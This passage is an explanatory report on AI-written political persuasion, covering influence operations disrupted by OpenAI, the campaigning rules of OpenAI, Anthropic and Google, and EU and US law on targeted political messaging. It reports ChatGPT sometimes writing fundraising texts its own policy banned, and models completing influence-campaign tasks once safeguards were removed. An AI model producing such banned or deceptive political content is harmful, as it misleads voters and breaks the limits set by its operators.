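None of this shows whether anyone changed their mind. For the Burke Institute, OpenAI counted views and followers and used the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread across platforms and into real audiences. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of category three, which means it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching a real audience. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but those followers may have already agreed with the channels. For the romance scam, the main evidence of impact was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their inputs suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

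Readers also can't tell how common such operations are. OpenAI wrote that it had banned "a cluster" of accounts in the Burke case but didn't give a number. It can report only the operations it detects, and in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) it acknowledges that much suspicious activity, such as translating a text or creating a website, looks the same as ordinary use.

A company also has a limited view of what happens on other services. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. A refusal or ban may therefore move an operation elsewhere without stopping it.

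Companies choose which cases to publish, and some of those cases involve their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that spread claims about AI data centres raising household electricity prices. OpenAI depends on such data centres, which is a good reason to let independent researchers examine the evidence, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. OpenAI could share the evidence with them without publishing detection methods that would help operators avoid future bans.

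People used by an influence operation may not know they are being used. One academic listed on the Burke Institute's website learned of it only when Fortune contacted her. In another Russian operation, local staff in Latin America apparently did research in good faith for a fake organisation without knowing who employed them, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

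Companies also publish persuasion results in the documents that accompany new models, as Google did with its manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro. These tests show what a model can do in a test setting, while the reports on influence operations describe real use but don't measure its effect. Figures on how often users raise politics would help link test results to real use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude, in which about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% (25 conversations) included a request for a voting recommendation. To estimate Claude's influence on those users, researchers would also need to know how it answered and how the users then voted.

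## What AI companies, advertising platforms and governments restrict

A campaign can build a targeting pipeline without researchers' code by renting a model and writing its own prompts. But it still needs a model, voter data and a way to reach voters, so AI companies, lawmakers and advertising platforms can each block part of the pipeline. They can also require senders to identify themselves. As of the end of 2026, EU law tightly restricts political adverts and the data behind them. In the US, companies set most of the limits on targeting voluntarily.

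### Three companies' rules on campaigning

OpenAI has the strictest rules. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit using the company's models to write campaign messages at scale, decide which voters should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to voters. The ban covers messages for a particular group "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, suggest slogans or help draft a speech. OpenAI says the limits give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI".

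Anthropic has relaxed its rules on political use twice. Anthropic (2024) banned all campaigning and lobbying with its model Claude, including requests for votes or donations. Anthropic (2025) narrowed the ban to deception and the targeting of voters through personal data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the version that took effect on 12 November 2026 no longer has a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

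Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now concentrates on deception. It forbids false political claims, fake personas, hidden sponsors and mass messages to voters "that conceal their artificial origin". Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI. The policy also forbids tracking people's online activity without their consent, which probably rules out using Claude to infer individual voters' politics from their posts. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* reports that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and made-up news sites.

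Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes or harmful health practices, in order to deceive", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such policies. The policy has no separate ban on campaigning.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help draft a candidate's speech | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
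| Write truthful campaign texts for women over 65 | Banned | Allowed | No specific ban |
| Choose which voters get which text | Banned | Allowed with lawfully obtained data | No specific ban |
| Run a bot that answers voters | Banned | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI | No specific ban |

Tailoring adds little to persuasion, so a ban on tailored texts alone would do little to stop people from being persuaded. OpenAI's ban on voter chatbots probably matters more, because conversations persuade people more than single messages do. Rules against deception address the wrong done to voters more directly, but they don't cover harms that involve no false statements, such as a party truthfully telling each group about a different policy.

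### What the campaign subscriptions show

In September 2026 the Washington Post found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the story at length. Two candidates said they had used the subscription for advertising, which OpenAI forbids. About 30 parties and political action committees also reported payments. The Republican National Committee spent the most, about $9,700.

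OpenAI allows a good deal of campaign work, so a campaign with a subscription has not necessarily broken the rules. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of consultants used AI every day, up from 34% a year earlier, but mainly for internal tasks.

The figure of 39 also understates how many campaigns use AI, according to consultants the Post interviewed. Federal rules require a campaign to itemise payments to a supplier only once they pass $200 in an election cycle, and a $20-a-month subscription takes 11 months to do that. A consultant who writes adverts with ChatGPT may not appear in the filings as an OpenAI customer. The filings show that some campaigns use ChatGPT and that at least two probably broke its rules, but not how many voters received a tailored message or whether it changed anyone's mind.

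The Post also tested how well OpenAI enforces its rules. In late July and early August, its reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several, although OpenAI had published its ban by June. When the reporters repeated the request in September, it refused. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a named candidate, then refused the same request later that day. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes similar failures that the Post found in 2023.

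Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI set up a "war room" before the midterms to look for violations of its rules. Better enforcement won't satisfy critics who disagree with the rules themselves. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the Post it makes no sense that a campaign can use ChatGPT to develop a childcare policy but not to write a social media post promoting it.

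Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports the company's own tests of two models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. The models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, in which a user tried to run an influence operation step by step, they did so 94% and 90% of the time. The tests counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude would refuse to tailor a truthful message.

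Violations also seem rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts requests that broke its election rules at about 0.002% of conversations, or roughly five in a sample of 250,000. But the figures cover Anthropic's consumer app, whereas a company sending millions of texts would normally connect its own software to the model. They also exclude violations that Anthropic failed to recognise.

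### What open-weight models do to these limits

A company can refuse a request or close an account only while the model runs on a service it controls. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see the prompts or withdraw access, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

In January 2024 OpenAI banned the start-up behind Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a group supporting him. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group reportedly planned to switch to an open-source model and try again.

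Today's texting companies have the same choice. CBS News reported that their bots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Using such a bot for a campaign would break OpenAI's rules, so its maker has to use another company's model, run an open one or ignore the rules. Since November, a campaign that OpenAI turns away can also use Anthropic's models if its bot discloses that it is AI.

Company limits still stop casual users and make the strongest models harder to misuse. Before releasing two models, Anthropic tested whether they could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half without them. An open model of similar ability would also complete more than half for a propagandist. However, much weaker models are good enough to write a 50-word text, and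 open models wrote two-thirds of the messages in Islam's audit.

### When a company treats persuasion as a severe risk

The usage rules cover what customers do with a model. Some companies also have safety frameworks, which list capabilities that would require extra precautions before or after a model's release. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework on an exploratory basis. King describes the threshold as covering models that people could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors in direct human-AI interactions" in ways that could lead to severe harm. According to Google's model card, Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the framework's thresholds.

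OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 version tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories. The revised framework focused on capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its instructions for how models should behave, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

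That decision is defensible because a persuasive model has no obvious point at which it becomes catastrophic, and small effects on individuals are hard to treat like instructions for making a weapon. But the change made the campaigning ban more important, and ChatGPT has applied that ban unevenly. A framework for severe harm can also miss damage that builds up gradually. Akbulut and colleagues studied minor harms partly because they may add up to serious harm to a society when they affect many people.

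European rules reduce the differences between the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks including harmful manipulation.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 restricts the use of data and the delivery of messages in political advertising, whichever model writes the message. The EU adopted it in March 2024, and most of it has applied since October 2025. It counts any message by or for a political actor, such as a party or candidate, as political advertising unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also counts a message from anyone that is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or legislation. The definition covers a party that sends its own texts as well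 as one that buys an advert.

For online political advertising, a sender may use personal data to select an audience only under three conditions:

- It collected the data from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising.
- It does not profile people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health.

The sender also may not target anyone at least a year below voting age. These conditions rule out most of the profiling that campaigns have traditionally done. A party can't use consumer records it has bought to predict who might support it and then send those people an online advert. It also can't use a language model to guess people's politics from what they write.

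The conditions also cover the software that platforms use to decide who sees an advert. If a platform uses personal data to find the people most likely to respond to a political advert, it needs their consent too. This matters because El Fraihi and colleagues found that wording alone could change who saw an advert, even when the advertiser chose no target audience.

Under the EU's regulation on political advertising, every political advert must carry a label that names the sponsor, identifies the election or law it concerns, and states whether it was targeted. A linked notice gives details such as the amount paid. Recipients of a targeted online advert must be able to find out the main targeting criteria and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it. The regulation does not require the sender to disclose that AI wrote the text. In the three months before an election, companies may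 not sell political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU. Fines can reach 6% of an organisation's annual income or budget.

### Meta and Google leave the market

Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU instead of adapting their systems to its regulation on political advertising. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop in October, citing legal uncertainty and operational difficulties. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) uses the regulation's definition of political advertising and bans all adverts that meet it.

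The bans go much further than the law, which allows honest, clearly labelled adverts to people who have agreed to receive them. They remove an opportunity for manipulation, but they also deprive small parties and charities of a cheap way to reach voters. They may block a charity's adverts calling for a new law on domestic violence, for example, because the adverts are designed to influence legislation. Parties can still post on social media, pay for posters and message people directly, though direct messages don't appear in a public advert library.

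Elsewhere, Google still sells political adverts, and its *Political content* describes regions where advertisers must verify their identity, disclose who paid and accept limits on targeting. Since 2020, Google has let election advertisers in the US target people by age, gender and postcode but not by party or voting history. ChatGPT, which began carrying adverts in 2026, did not accept political ones during the midterms, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*.

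### Article 5 and "significant harm"

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this condition with process harm, which does not depend on the result. A regulator can more easily prove that a chatbot talked a pensioner out of her savings than that it wrongly influenced her vote. If thousands of people each receive a slightly manipulative message, a regulator may struggle to show significant harm to any of them, even if the messages affect an election result.

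Other parts of the act would cover more campaign software. The act classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not delay Article 5. A separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2026.

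### US rules on AI calls and texts

US federal law restricts AI voices more than AI text. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A campaign therefore needs a person's consent before making an automated AI voice call to their mobile phone. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court ruled that courts do not have to accept the commission's reading of the act.

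The same act requires consent for texts sent with an autodialler, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. A campaign that texts chosen voters from a list usually falls outside the definition, even if software writes every message. Phone networks also require political committees to register and prove their identity before sending bulk texts from ordinary numbers. Registration helps identify the sender but doesn't show whether a person wrote the text.

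States have filled some of the gap. California and North Dakota, for example, have disclosure rules for campaign bots. The Post counted more than 30 states with laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), but states often lack the money to enforce them, and opponents have challenged some as unconstitutional. OpenAI has endorsed two federal bills. One would ban deceptive AI-generated audio and images of federal candidates, and the other would provide guidance for election offices, but neither would stop a campaign from sending a truthful text tailored to someone's age.

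### One text to women over 65

Suppose a party has a model write this message for women over 65: "Your pension has not kept up with prices. Our candidate will raise it." The party sends it through a messaging app in the EU and as an ordinary text in the US. The table shows how the main rules would apply.

| Question | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| May the party select women over 65? | Yes, if they gave it their details and agreed to political advertising | Yes, usually from the voter file and commercial data |
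| May it select only likely supporters of a rival? | No, because that uses political opinions | Yes |
| Must the message disclose that it is targeted? | Yes | No federal rule requires it |
| Must a bot that answers replies identify itself? | Yes | In some states |
| Could the party buy an advert instead? | Not from Meta or Google | Yes, within the platforms' limits |

Age and gender do not count as sensitive data under EU law, so the party can use them with consent. If the party sent an ordinary text message in the EU, the message would still need the label, but it is less clear whether the conditions for online targeting would apply. General data protection law would limit the party's use of the phone numbers either way.

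OpenAI's rules would stop the party from writing the text with ChatGPT in either place. Anthropic's rules would allow it, but might not if the model wrote "as women over 65, we deserve better", because the false "we" might break the rule against fake personas.

If the message falsely warned that the other party would stop pensions next month, it would break all three companies' rules against deception. In the EU it might also exploit a weakness due to age, but Article 5 would apply only if somebody could show that significant harm was likely. The case would be much stronger if the message panicked a woman into selling her home than if it changed her vote.

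### Why a flu reminder faces different rules

OpenAI's campaigning ban would not apply to a clinic that used the same model to remind women over 65 about a flu vaccine, because the reminder supports no candidate, party or ballot measure. ChatGPT also accepts some health adverts, as Southern (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

Anthropic sets extra conditions for medical advice to individuals. If Claude uses a woman's records to recommend a treatment, a qualified person must review the recommendation before she receives it, and the sender must tell her that AI helped produce it. The conditions do not apply to general information or to a fixed rule, such as sending everyone over 65 the same reminder. The clinic's nurse, who already reads every text, could meet the review requirement if she is qualified to judge the advice.

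The EU's political advertising rules also exempt official information from public authorities, provided it is not designed to influence a vote or a law. A health agency's flu vaccination campaign is therefore exempt, but a charity's campaign for compulsory vaccination counts as political advertising. Data protection law lets a clinic use medical records to provide care, so it can select patients with asthma, but a political party could not do so for an online advert. US health privacy law also allows a clinic to use its own records to remind patients about vaccines.

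False health claims may be easier to prohibit than false political ones. An AI system that deceives older women into refusing a vaccine could cause serious illness, which fits the idea of significant harm in Article 5 of the EU AI Act much better than a changed vote does. But the regulator would still have to find out who sent the message and show that harm was likely.
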